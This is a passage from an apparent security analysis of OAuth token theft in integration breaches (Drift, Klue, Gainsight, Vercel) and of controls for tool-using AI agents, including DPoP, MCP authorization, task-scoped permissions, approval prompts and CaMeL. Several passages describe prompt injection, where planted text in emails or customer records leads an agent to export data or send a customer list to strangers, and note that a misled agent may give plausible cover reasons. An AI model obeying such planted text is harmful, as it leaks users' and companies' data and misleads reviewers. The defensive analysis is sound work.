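Agents will probably lengthen credential lifetimes unless someone prevents it. Suppose Dana connects three assistants to her mail in a month and keeps one. The other two may still hold working tokens a year later, much as Klue's abandoned pilot left a credential behind. A search for idle applications may miss them, because an assistant that checks her mailbox every hour looks busy even if she has stopped reading its output. Each check can also restart the countdown on a token that expires only when it goes unused.

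How long an intruder spends inside the vendor depends more on whether the attacker uses agents than on whether the victim does. The intrusion in Anthropic's case took three hours, while five months passed between the first access to Salesloft's GitHub account and the first theft through Drift. The comparison is rough, because the Drift intruder may have chosen to wait and the two intruders faced different systems. But a vendor has far fewer chances to notice an intruder who needs only a few hours to steal customers' tokens.

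Agents may speed up copying very little, since ordinary scripts were already fast. In the 2025 Cloudflare breach, the preparation took much longer than the theft. Cloudflare reports that the intruder entered its Salesforce instance late on 12 August and explored it, on and off, for about 37 hours. After a two-day pause, the intruder returned to check the size of the collection of support cases, and on 17 August copied their text in just over three minutes.

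An AI agent could shorten that preparation considerably. Anthropic describes operators who give an AI a general goal and let it figure out an environment they don't understand themselves. If exploring a customer's account takes ten minutes instead of 37 hours, defenders lose most of the time they had to prevent the theft.

Revoking access may take longer for an agent because it can have so many connections. Composio had to deal with roughly a hundred kinds, including some that only the users or their administrators could cancel. A company that runs its own agent can stop it immediately, but that doesn't disable copied tokens, so the company still has to cancel each one with the service that issued it.

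None of the four intervals quite fits an attack that misleads an agent with planted text. The attacker may never hold a credential or enter the victim's systems. A sentence in a customer record could sit unread for two months, cause a theft within a single task and remain there after the company has shut down the agent. By the usual definition, there might be a few seconds of dwell time or none. A better measure for this threat is how long the agent could have read the text.

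### Whether agents are harder to monitor

Microsoft's alerts depend on an application behaving consistently, which an agent may not do. If the forecasting tool suddenly reads support cases, somebody should investigate, but Dana's agent might read them for the first time because a customer has complained.

Suppose a company has 50 connected applications and gets an alert whenever one of them reads an unfamiliar type of record. If the applications are fixed programs and each does this innocently once in 500 days, the security team gets about 36 false alarms a year. If they are agents and each does it innocently once in five days, the team gets about 3,650. These numbers are invented, but a team that has to find one real theft among thousands of alerts will probably miss it or turn the alert off.

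Some signs of an intruder still apply to agents. An agent that runs on its maker's servers should send its requests from there, whatever Dana asks it to do. Request volume is a less reliable sign than it is for a fixed program, because Dana may sometimes want a year of accounts. But she is unlikely to want every record in the company at three in the morning.

Agents can also leave much better records than other integrations. The platform's log for the forecasting tool lists its requests but not the reasons for them. An agent's software can record what Dana asked, every tool the agent called and the reasoning the model wrote down. A reviewer who sees a large export could look up the instruction behind it and quickly tell whether the export was legitimate. If the agent called the export tool straight after reading a stranger's email, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect that the email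 contained instructions the agent had followed.

Such records could help even when a thief uses a stolen token without involving the agent. The thief's requests would appear in Salesforce's log with no matching tool call in the agent's log, so a company that regularly compared the two could find the theft without defining normal behaviour. WorkOS did a small-scale version of this matching with the researcher's records and identified the agent within days. But the researcher volunteered those records, and they played no part in discovering the breach.

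The customer needs both logs, but the agent's maker usually has one and the platform has the other. WorkOS concluded from its own breach that monitoring has to connect suspicious activity across systems, which is harder when different companies run them. An intruder who has breached the agent's maker might also alter the records. The Drift intruder deleted the copying job at Cloudflare, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

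The model's written reasoning deserves less trust than the list of tool calls, because a misled agent may give a plausible reason for a harmful action, and the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that determined its choice. Detailed logs are also valuable to attackers. Bot Mutiny reported that an attack on a supplier of Warp, which makes a coding environment for agents, had exposed agents' logs, and that Warp's chief executive thought that about 1% of its users might be affected.

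Agents seem harder to monitor with the alerts that companies use today, but easier to investigate afterwards. Monitoring gets harder as soon as a company connects an agent, while investigation gets easier only if someone keeps complete records and compares them with the platform's.

### Why a shorter dwell time may not reduce the loss

In the documented cases, intruders did not copy data at a steady rate from the moment they gained access, so halving the dwell time would not necessarily halve the damage.

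Let *a* be the time an intruder spends preparing, *c* the time the copying takes and *T* the time until someone ends the access. If the copying itself runs at a steady rate, the share of the data lost is:

- nothing, if *T* is less than *a*
- (*T* − *a*)/*c*, if *T* lies between *a* and *a* + *c*
- everything the intruder wanted, if *T* is greater than *a* + *c*.

For Cloudflare's Salesforce instance in 2025, *a* was about four days and 13 hours, and *c* was 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August, more than a week after the intruder had entered. Ending it sooner would have helped little unless they had done so before the intruder began copying the support cases. If they had ended it after five days, Cloudflare would have lost the same cases, whereas after four it would have lost only what the intruder had copied while exploring.

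Faster attackers are therefore a problem even if average dwell times fall. If an agent cuts *a* from four days to ten minutes, a company that has reduced its response time from a week to a day will still respond too late to prevent any of the loss.

A quick response helps more when there are many victims. Suppose a thief holds tokens for 300 customers and takes as long to copy each one's data as the Drift intruder took to copy Cloudflare's cases. Copying from one customer at a time would take about 17 hours, so cutting off the tokens after eight hours would protect more than half of the customers. A thief who copied from ten at once would finish in less than two hours. Customers' databases vary in size, but the estimate suggests how Klue's thief could have stolen data from many companies in about a day.

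The limited public record fits this picture. Drift's theft period was about twelve times as long as Klue's, yet a similar number of companies, between 20 and 30, had confirmed an impact within a few weeks of each breach. Disclosure is too uneven to support a close comparison. Still, the Klue thieves took everything they could reach at Huntress within one day. One victim of the 2025 telephone campaign fared better, noticing after the callers had copied about 10% of the data.

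Credentials inside the stolen records stay usable even longer. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August 2025, six days after the theft. Between 26 and 29 August, Cloudflare replaced the API tokens it found in the stolen text, so a thief could have tried them for at least nine days. Customers had to change any other passwords themselves, but Cloudflare didn't formally notify them until 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

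## Defences tested by the documented breaches

In August 2025, the Drift intruder tried stolen tokens on the Salesforce accounts of two security companies, Okta and Zscaler. Zscaler lost customer data, but Okta did not. Very few comparisons like this exist, but they are the best available evidence about which defences work.

### What counts as evidence

After a breach, security companies publish advice about what would have prevented it. ThreatLocker, for example, wrote after the Klue breach that one of its products "would have stopped attackers" from using stolen credentials to enter Klue's cloud environment. That prediction may be true, but it is untested, and it assumes that Klue would have set the product up correctly and that the intruder would not have found another way in.

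By a stricter standard, a defence has worked only if a named organisation reports that the defence stopped or limited a real attack. Most published advice doesn't meet this standard because it rests on reasoning about the attack rather than a reported result, though it may still be good advice.

The standard has its own bias, because blocked attempts seldom become public. Companies usually have to tell customers when their data is stolen, but they have little reason to announce a theft they blocked and may not even notice it. Nearly 40 companies had disclosed that they were caught up in the Drift thefts when CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared. If some setting had protected another 200 of the roughly 700 organisations at risk, the public record could look the same. Published cases can therefore show that a defence can work,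 but not how often it does.

A company can also escape harm because nobody attacked it. RH-ISAC reproduces a statement from Payoneer, a payments company, that the Anodot breach had not affected it. The statement doesn't mention an attempted attack, so it isn't evidence that any of Payoneer's defences worked.

### Limits on network addresses

Okta used Drift, so it searched its logs when it learned of the breach. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone had tried to access one of the company's Salesforce instances with a stolen Drift token. The attempts failed because they came from a network address that Okta had not approved. They also matched the signs Google had published for the campaign, so the same intruder was very likely responsible.

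Zscaler had no such limit for Drift. It lost business contacts, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Salesforce alerted the company about a week after the thefts ended, and Zscaler revoked the token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point", its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it.

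Okta and Zscaler are both large security companies, so expertise doesn't explain their different outcomes. The failed attempts in Okta's logs are direct evidence that the address limit made the difference, and Curry drew the same lesson for Zscaler. This is the clearest published case of a defence stopping a stolen integration token, although Okta is the only source for it and sells related products.

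The attacker did not try very hard to get around Okta's limit on IP addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, described a short burst of attempts and suspected that a single script had hit every target. The limit blocked those attempts, but it might not have stopped someone who sent the same requests through Drift's servers, whose addresses Okta had to allow.

Okta also escaped the Gainsight breach three months later, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls. This case doesn't meet the standard, because Okta describes no attempt to use a Gainsight token against it. The file of tokens that the supposed intruder sent to Mandiant covered only some of Gainsight's customers, and Okta may not have been among them.

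According to that article, Salesloft and Gainsight had both published the IP addresses their products connected from, and Salesforce already let customers restrict an application to listed addresses. The other victims could therefore have set the same limit before the thefts.

Limiting access to approved IP addresses would probably have helped at Klue too. Obsidian Security's *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026) examined activity at several victims and found that Klue's product normally connected from Google's cloud, while the thief connected from elsewhere. The limit would not have blocked requests sent from Klue's own integration service.

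The FBI and Mandiant both recommend restricting the IP addresses from which integrations can connect. Of the dozens of measures in Mandiant's guidance, this is one of the few publicly reported to have stopped an attacker from using a stolen integration token.

### The failed attempt on Salesforce data in April 2026

The intruders who stole tokens from Anodot also tried to take data from Salesforce, but RH-ISAC reports that they were detected before they succeeded. ShinyHunters, which claimed the thefts, confirmed that the attempt failed and said that "AI detection" had blocked it.

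Extortionists usually exaggerate their success, so an admission of failure is more believable than most of their claims, but it is still poor evidence about the defence. RH-ISAC doesn't name whoever detected the attempt, and the only description of the detection method comes from the attackers, who probably couldn't see what gave them away. The detector could have been a language model, a simple statistical rule or a person.

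The case therefore only partly meets the standard. It shows that defenders can catch an intruder with valid tokens before any data leaves, which did not happen at Drift or Klue. But the detection protected only Salesforce. The same intruders stole data from more than a dozen companies, mostly through Snowflake, which locked the accounts it thought were at risk only after noticing unusual activity.

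### Storing secrets so that nobody can read them back

In the April 2026 breach, the intruder decrypted Vercel customers' ordinary settings. Vercel stores settings marked as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, and it reported no evidence that anyone had read those.

This is good evidence that the storage limited the loss, because the intruder was collecting settings and had most reason to want the marked ones. It is slightly weaker than Okta's evidence, because Vercel has not described a failed attempt to read them. At least one customer chose not to rely on this protection. Trunk's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) says the company replaced every key it had stored with Vercel, whether marked or not.

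Vercel protected only the settings that customers had marked. Trend Micro argues that this design made the breach worse, because anyone with enough internal access could read unmarked keys by default. The company has since announced stronger defaults.

An integration vendor can't copy this defence completely. It could stop its employees from reading customers' tokens, but not an intruder who had changed the software that uses them, as happened at Klue.

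### Cancelling every token at once

A platform can end an application's access for all its customers in a single step. Google did this within an hour during the 2017 Google Docs worm, which is the best example because the attack was still spreading when Google stopped it.

In the Drift breach, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the application's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) states that this ended the intruder's access to Salesforce through Drift. That prevented further theft by this route, but it may not have interrupted a theft in progress, because the last known copying took place around 18 August and the intruder may already have finished.

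Obsidian Security's account of the Klue thefts, which describes four victims, gives some idea of how much theft cancelling the tokens earlier could have prevented. The thief began on one account, turned to two more about three and a half hours later, and reached the fourth after about eleven hours. At one of the middle two, the thief looked around for about six and a half hours before copying in bulk. Cancelling every token after three hours would therefore have protected three of the four companies, and cancelling them after nine hours would have protected two from bulk theft. Klue and Salesforce took about a day to cancel them.

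Cancellation also has to cover every credential and session the thief holds. Huntress advised other Klue victims to consider ending all active sessions on the affected services, because revoking the integration might not be enough. Composio could not cancel some of its users' credentials. Okta promotes IPSIE, a proposed industry standard that would let one service warn others about a compromised account and revoke tokens in a common way. Such a standard might have shortened the eight-day gap between cancelling Drift's Salesforce tokens and cancelling its mailbox tokens, but no published case has tested it.

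### Defences that did not stop the thefts

Multi-factor authentication, password resets and login alerts all protect the login, but a token gives access without a login. The FBI warns that a malicious application bypasses all three once a user has approved it. A token stolen from a vendor also does. A company that resets its passwords may also think it has removed the intruder and leave the token active.

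Second factors work against stolen passwords. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter the Snowflake accounts of dozens of companies, and Okta notes that many, if not most, of those accounts did not require a second factor. In 2026, the Anodot intruders took data from the same platform with tokens. RH-ISAC's alert about the 2026 breach advised companies to turn on second factors, particularly for Snowflake accounts that outside integrations could reach. This is sound advice against attacks like the one in 2024, but it would not have stopped the Anodot intruders.

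Security questionnaires and certificates failed less visibly. Before using Drift, Zscaler sent Salesloft a security questionnaire, which Salesloft passed. Curry told CyberScoop that Salesloft had probably passed hundreds or thousands of others. He still did not know how Drift stored its tokens or how the intruder got them out. Vendors are asked in a questionnaire whether they have a policy for protecting credentials. Their answers are unlikely to reveal that one old credential still works, which is apparently how the Klue intruder got in.

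Context.ai also had certificates. Context.ai's *The compliance program* lists SOC 2, an independent audit of a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve, a compliance company, had handled Context.ai's certifications. An anonymous whistleblower has accused Delve of faking customer data and using auditors who approved companies without proper checks. Delve denies the accusation. If it is true, the breach is weak evidence about certificates in general, because Context.ai's controls may never have been checked. Salesloft is the better test because many customers assessed it separately.

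Certificates could not have helped Vercel, because it had not chosen Context.ai as a supplier and so would not have asked to see them. One employee had joined the service alone, and Vercel's vendor checks did not cover that. *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, from the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, calls this a "definition gap".

### Salesforce's limits on uninstalled applications

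Salesforce announced its first major change on 18 August 2025, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce hardens connected apps security amid social engineering attacks*. That was two days before it cancelled Drift's tokens, so the change responded to the telephone campaign, not the Drift thefts.

Under Salesforce's rule, most users can no longer connect to applications that an administrator has not installed in the company's account. According to SearchUnify's *Salesforce Connected App Usage Restrictions Are Coming* (2025), the rule was scheduled to roll out to existing customers from 2 to 17 September 2025, and they can't turn it off.

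Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) describes several exceptions. Anyone who had already approved an uninstalled application could generally keep using it, unless it used a connection method called the device flow. Administrators can also give trusted users permission to approve uninstalled applications. A broader permission also covers applications that the company has blocked. Salesforce advises granting both sparingly.

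Under this rule, a caller can no longer talk an ordinary employee into approving a false Data Loader. The caller has to find someone with a special permission, and a large company may have only a few such people. This improves on the old defaults, but it does not prevent the vendor breaches, because installed applications keep working as before. A company that had properly reviewed and installed Klue's product got no protection from the rule.

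Later events don't clearly show whether the rule works. In January 2026, Mandiant reported that groups using the ShinyHunters name were telephoning employees to steal their company logins, then registering their own devices as second factors. Someone who can log in as an employee has less need for a malicious application. The attackers may have changed their method because Salesforce had blocked the easier one, but Mandiant doesn't say so, and the 2025 callers had already been phishing for passwords. Mandiant's help desk cases don't settle the question either, because Mandiant did not say on which platforms staff had approved the malicious applications.

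### Salesforce's rules for partners

The rules that Salesforce set for its partners in 2026 come closer to the weakness behind the vendor breaches. There are four of them, and each blocks a different use of a stolen credential:

| Rule | What a thief can no longer do | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who started the login (PKCE) | Intercept the temporary code from a user's approval and exchange it for a token | Any token stolen later |
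| Refresh tokens that change at every use | Use an old copy after the application has refreshed its access | Copying each new token while still inside the vendor |
| Expiry after 30 days without use | Revive a forgotten token | Any token in regular use |
| Approved addresses for refresh tokens | Get new access tokens from an unapproved address | An access token already stolen, until it expires; requests for new tokens from the vendor's own systems |

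The first rule would not have prevented any of the documented thefts, because none involved an intercepted code. The second could have helped a great deal at Gainsight, where the tokens in the intruder's file were at least two years old. If they were refresh tokens, as seems likely, the copies would have stopped working the next time Gainsight's software renewed its access.

Changing the refresh token at every use can also reveal a theft. If a thief uses the token first, the vendor's copy stops working, and Salesforce tells partners that a rejected token sometimes means it was stolen.

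The address rule applies only to requests for new access tokens, whereas the limit that protected Okta blocked the request for data. The Klue intruder stole both access tokens and refresh tokens, so even under this new rule the intruder could have used each access token until it expired.

Klue's breach probably didn't test these rules, although it came a month after the published deadline of 11 May. Lightico (2026), a Salesforce partner, told its customers that Salesforce had notified it of the requirements on 27 May and would enforce them worldwide by 25 June. Formstack, another partner, gave the date as 24 June. The Klue thefts took place on 11 and 12 June, before either date. Docusign (2026) was still introducing the four rules in its products in early August.

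No later breach with published details appears to have tested them either. The intruder at WorkOS in October, for example, used an exposed internal tool rather than a partner's Salesforce token.

### Microsoft's risk scores and lists of unused applications

In July 2026, Microsoft's security product began giving a risk score to each application connected to a company's Salesforce account. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how the application behaves, how it is used and how sensitive its permissions are. A company can set a limit above which the product raises an alert or takes action. The product also lists applications with powerful permissions and those that have been inactive for a long time.

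Microsoft announced these features a month after the Klue thefts and reported no case in which they had stopped a theft. A list of inactive applications is meant to find unused connections like Zscaler's to Drift, but a list set to 90 days would have missed that one. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July and the thefts ended around 18 August, so the connection had been idle for seven weeks at most.

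Customers of Drift, Gainsight and Klue might have expected high risk scores and accepted them, because the products needed broad access to work. A score could help a company decide which integrations to restrict first, but it can't identify which vendor will be breached next, because none of the factors Microsoft names measures how well a vendor guards its tokens.

Behavioural monitoring has somewhat better support. Obsidian Security found that Klue's product had behaved very consistently before the theft, and that Obsidian's own software had raised alerts about the change at affected customers. Obsidian sells that software and doesn't say that any alert led a customer to cut off access in time. The evidence shows that the theft was detectable, but not that monitoring stopped it.

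### How many companies use such controls

A survey suggests that many companies struggle with even basic controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, questioned 420 IT and security professionals for a 2025 report on SaaS security. Of these, 58% said their organisations had difficulty enforcing least privilege, the principle that each account should have only the access it needs. Monitoring non-human accounts, such as those that applications use, is more relevant to integrations, and 46% reported trouble with it.

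Valence Security, which sells products for these problems, sponsored the survey. The first figure would be accurate to within about five percentage points if the 420 respondents were a random sample, but people who answer industry surveys are not. The questions also measured difficulty rather than results. A company that reports a struggle may be trying harder than one that reports none, and the survey can't show whether either would have stopped a thief.

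Adoption also depends on what platforms offer. Okta wants to restrict access by IP address on all the services it uses but says many providers don't support this. Customers therefore can't repeat its success with Salesforce on every service.

Platforms that introduce stricter rules often exempt existing applications. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* requires public applications created on or after 1 April 2026 to use tokens that expire, but exempts older applications. Such exemptions spare developers a great deal of work, but they also leave the oldest tokens in use. Gainsight's breach involved tokens from as early as 2017, and the company now warns in *What Can I Do Today?*, a guide for chief executives of software companies, that old credentials have "a long half-life".

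### What strict controls cost

To set up its address limit, Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses and configure the limits for people and software separately. Bradbury told CyberScoop that setting up limits for integrations can take "days and weeks" of testing and investigation, and that each vendor in the chain has to help. A vendor that moves to new servers without warning may lock itself out.

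Salesforce's changes put smaller burdens on many more companies. Qlik, which makes data software, could not move its customers' connections to the new rules automatically, so each customer had to change a setting and log in again. Revenue.io warned in *Migration to Salesforce External Client Apps* that customers who missed its 12 February 2026 deadline would lose access to the product and that their data would stop updating. In *Why Can't I Connect Salesforce OAuth Despite Assigning the Right Permissions?*, a post on the automation company Pipedream's forum, a user reported trouble making a legitimate connection, apparently because of the limits on uninstalled applications.

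Refresh tokens that change at every use can also break software. If a program makes two renewal requests at the same moment, the first may cancel the token that the second is using. Salesforce warns partners to prepare for this, and it doesn't let them turn the setting off once they've enabled it.

Emergency cancellation is the most disruptive control. Klue suspended its connections to several services besides Salesforce, and VPNCentral's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse* reports that Salesforce disabled the Klue application. Every customer lost the service, including those whose data had not been accessed. CrowdStrike finished its investigation on 30 June, more than two weeks after the theft, and Klue was still restoring connections when it published the findings.

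These drawbacks help explain why companies leave access in place. Zscaler kept its Drift token for several weeks to make sure that cancelling it would not break anything. This was ordinary caution and would usually have done no harm.

### Who should have prevented the thefts

In each breach, the platform, the vendor and the customer could all have acted differently. Salesforce could have required address limits earlier. Salesloft and Klue could have kept intruders away from their stored tokens. Customers could have restricted or removed the connections.

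Okta's experience is the strongest argument for holding customers responsible, because the feature existed, the vendors had published their addresses, and at least one customer had used them. Okta itself tells customers to act but doesn't go as far as holding them responsible. Bradbury directs much of his criticism at software companies, which he says should give security features more priority relative to those that bring in revenue.

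Huntress, which lost data, replies that companies in such a supply chain can suffer harm "without any fault of their own". That is true of the break-in at Klue, which no customer could have prevented. It is less clearly true of the data loss that followed, since a customer could have limited what Klue's token could read and perhaps where it worked. But if a precaution takes weeks and very few companies take it, a victim's failure to take it is better explained by the difficulty than by carelessness.

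The amount of work involved is a more useful guide than blame to who should set address limits. If each of Drift's roughly 700 exposed customers had needed a week to set one up, together they would have spent about 700 weeks entering much the same list. Under Salesforce's new rules, the vendor enters its addresses once and the limit applies for every customer. The vendor also knows its network best and will be the first to know when an address changes.

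Salesforce had to make that arrangement compulsory because a limit burdens the vendor, while its customers suffer most of the loss without one. It now threatens to suspend partners who don't comply. Customers still have work that only they can do. Salesforce and Salesloft had no way of knowing that Zscaler had stopped using Drift, so only Zscaler could have decided in July that it no longer needed the token.

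## Controls for agents that use tools

Okta's IP address restriction blocked a stolen Drift token because Drift connected from a short list of known servers. An agent on Dana's laptop may connect from her home, a hotel or a train, so the same restriction works only if her employer routes the agent's traffic through a fixed address. Other controls protect the credential itself or restrict what the agent can decide to do with it. Few of these have been tested in publicly known attacks, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests and from working out what the controls would have changed in past breaches.

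### Tokens that expire quickly

A short-lived access token limits how long a stolen copy works. If a token lasts 15 minutes and a thief copies it at a random moment, the copy works for another seven and a half minutes on average. A thief who still has to find the valuable records can do little in that time. But after exploring the account, the Drift intruder needed only minutes to copy Cloudflare's support cases, so a thief who already knows what to take may need only one token.

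Refresh tokens weaken this protection, but agents can't easily do without them. Tabata expects them to become particularly important for agents that keep working long after the user has left.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require that refresh tokens for public clients either change at every use or work only with a matching key, and WorkOS repeats this rule in its guidance. Public clients are applications that can't keep a secret, such as a program on a user's laptop. A service that runs agents on its own servers can normally keep a secret, so the rule doesn't cover the refresh tokens it stores.

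### Tokens tied to a key

A sender-constrained token works only for a client that holds a particular secret key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardised one way to do this. If Dana's agent used DPoP to reach the customer database, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may see.
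2. When the software asks for an access token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the platform ties the token to the public one.
3. With every request, the software sends the token and a short message signed with the private key. The message states the time and the type and address of the request.
4. The platform checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if they don't match.

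A thief who finds the token in a log file can send it but can't sign the message, so the platform refuses the request. An old signed message from the same log wouldn't help much either, because it works for only one kind of request and the platform can reject it as out of date.

According to the full title of WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), such tokens "make token theft a non-event". That is fair for the log file case, but not for an intruder who controls the system that holds both the token and the key. This intruder can copy both, or make the system sign whatever requests they want. At Klue, the intruder changed the code of the service that used customers' tokens, and that service would also have needed access to the keys.

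A vendor can improve on this by keeping the key in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder inside the vendor's systems could still obtain signatures, but only until the vendor shut them out. At Gainsight, this would probably have made the attackers' file of old tokens useless.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, recommends DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft, but the core MCP rules still call for clients to send bearer tokens.

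### What the MCP rules require

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, released on 28 July 2026, apply only to servers that use authorization. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, so that any other server can detect that the token was issued for a different server and refuse it. Servers also may not pass the agent's token to another service.

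Suppose Dana's agent connects to a calendar server and a mail server, and an intruder breaks into the calendar server. The intruder can collect every token that arrives there. If the mail server accepted those tokens too, a single break-in would give access to both services. If servers passed tokens through, Salesforce's records also wouldn't show whether a request came from Dana's agent or from a server in between.

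Because of the ban, a company that runs such a server for many customers has to protect another store of tokens. The rules also don't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the service it was issued for. They recommend short-lived access tokens but don't require them.

One change from July 2026 addresses a problem that is more common with agents. In ordinary OAuth, thousands of applications may rely on one authorization server. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that MCP reverses this, since one agent application may deal with a dozen authorization servers that it discovers while running. An attacker who runs one of these servers can try to make the application send it a credential that belongs to another server. The change requires clients to check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it.

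Tigera, which sells software for governing agents, also lists what the rules leave out. Two hundred agents behind one application share one identity, so a log can show which application misused a token but not which agent. A scope controls whether the application gets in, but can't express that a finance agent may read the ledger but not transfer money. The rules also don't require anyone to record these decisions. The list suits Tigera's product, but these gaps would have mattered in several of the breaches, where victims struggled to reconstruct what an intruder had done.

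### Access that the employer controls

Under MCP's ordinary rules, Dana approves each server herself, just as the Vercel employee approved Context.ai. Cross App Access moves the decision to her employer's identity provider, the system through which staff log in to their work applications. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the MCP version:

1. Dana logs in to the agent's software with her work account.
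2. The software asks the identity provider for permission to reach a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which teams may use that server, and issues a signed statement if the policy allows it.
4. The software gives this statement to the server's own authorization server and receives an access token.

Dana never sees a consent screen for the server, so nobody can talk her into approving a malicious request for access to it. The scheme also keeps work data out of personal accounts, because she doesn't choose which account to connect. When she leaves the company, an administrator can withdraw all her agent access in one place.

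According to Model Context Protocol, withdrawal takes effect immediately in every client. That should hold for new tokens, but if a thief already has a copy of an access token, the server's side, which issued it, may keep accepting it until it expires.

The scheme doesn't stop Dana from connecting another agent in the old way, so her employer would have to block that separately. It also makes the identity provider a more attractive target. The intruder who got into Cloudflare in November 2023 used credentials stolen in a breach at Okta, an identity provider.

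By late 2026, companies could use the scheme, but support was patchy. Carleton (2026), one of MCP's core maintainers, declared the extension stable on 18 June. Okta was the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic had built the extension into Claude. Model Context Protocol listed seven services that supported it, including Asana, Figma, Linear and Atlassian, though Atlassian described its own support as a private beta. Auth0, which sells login software to developers, offered its version for agent applications only as early access. Okta has since announced more than 25 new integrations. The underlying standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), was still a draft in May.

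### Guidance from NIST

NIST, the US standards agency, has no finished guidance on agent identity yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents inside companies. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Most of the paper is a list of questions, including how to identify an agent, revoke its keys and tie its actions to a person's authorization.

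*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them, and the project page at its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as open for comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) A practice guide with worked examples should follow.

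*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) gives draft recommendations on tokens in general for government agencies and cloud providers. NIST's post gives the most direct advice for agents. It says each agent should have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, and should not use a user's password. It also recommends tokens that suit the agent's lifespan, so that an agent created for one job doesn't leave behind a credential that lasts a year.

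### Permission for a single task

None of these controls would stop a misled agent from using its own valid token. To reduce the harm, a company can limit the token to the task. If Dana asks for a summary of late sales in the northern region, the agent's token could allow it to read only those sales and stop working when the summary is finished.

Ordinary OAuth scopes are usually too coarse for controlling agents that use tools. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an application request more specific permissions, and Transaction Tokens, a draft specification that aims to narrow permissions each time one agent hands work to another.

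Someone or something still has to choose the permission, and Dana won't want to write one for every request. Her agent's model could write it, but if the model has already read a stranger's email, the email may cause it to request too much access. It is safer to set the permission from Dana's request alone, before the agent reads anything else. That works for the sales summary but not for "find out why this customer is angry", because the agent finds out what access it needs only as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but don't offer an answer.

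Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server should specify which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which may include some the request doesn't need. The list should contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but the client depends on the server to keep it that short.

### Asking a person first

An agent's software can require Dana's approval before an action. This could prevent harm from a misled agent if she reads the approval request.

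NIST doubts that people will keep reading agents' requests. It compares the requests to MFA bombing, in which an attacker sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. NIST argues that users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, but it gives no figure for how many agent requests people approve unread. The 2025 telephone campaign provides some evidence about approvals in general, since employees approved an application that could export customer records in bulk. However, a caller was deceiving them, and tiredness may have played no part.

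Simple arithmetic supports NIST's worry. Suppose Dana's agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. On average, she would see one harmful request every 100 working days. Clicking "allow" without reading would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, but she would have no way to tell when a request was the harmful one.

Fewer approval requests would help, so the software could ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending mail outside the company, changing a supplier's bank details or publishing code. Each request should also show the real recipient and attachment, taken from the action itself. If the model writes the description, an agent misled by a stranger's email may describe a theft as a routine reply.

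NIST also mentions approved "flight plans". Dana would approve a list of steps once, at the start, and the software would restrict the agent to those steps. She would have one thing to read instead of dozens, but she would have to judge the steps before seeing their results.

### Approved tools at fixed versions

A company can restrict its agents to tool versions that its specialists have reviewed. This would have kept out the malicious update to postmark-mcp.

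Fixing a tool's version works for a program on Dana's computer, because the software can check that the file hasn't changed. It works much less well for a remote MCP server, because the operator can replace the program behind the same address at any time, and the agent sees only the tool descriptions and the results. A company that approves a remote tool is in effect approving its operator. The company can require a new review when the descriptions change, but it couldn't tell from outside if the server quietly started keeping copies of what it receives.

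### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that a model may be misled by text it reads, so it prevents that model from choosing actions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two separate models. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but can't use any tools.

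Suppose Dana writes, "Find Marco's email about the renewal and send the price in it to our lawyer." The planning model turns this into a short program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the price, looks up the lawyer's address and sends the message. Ordinary software then runs the program. If the email contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the instruction may well affect the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that sends the list and the quarantined model can't add one.

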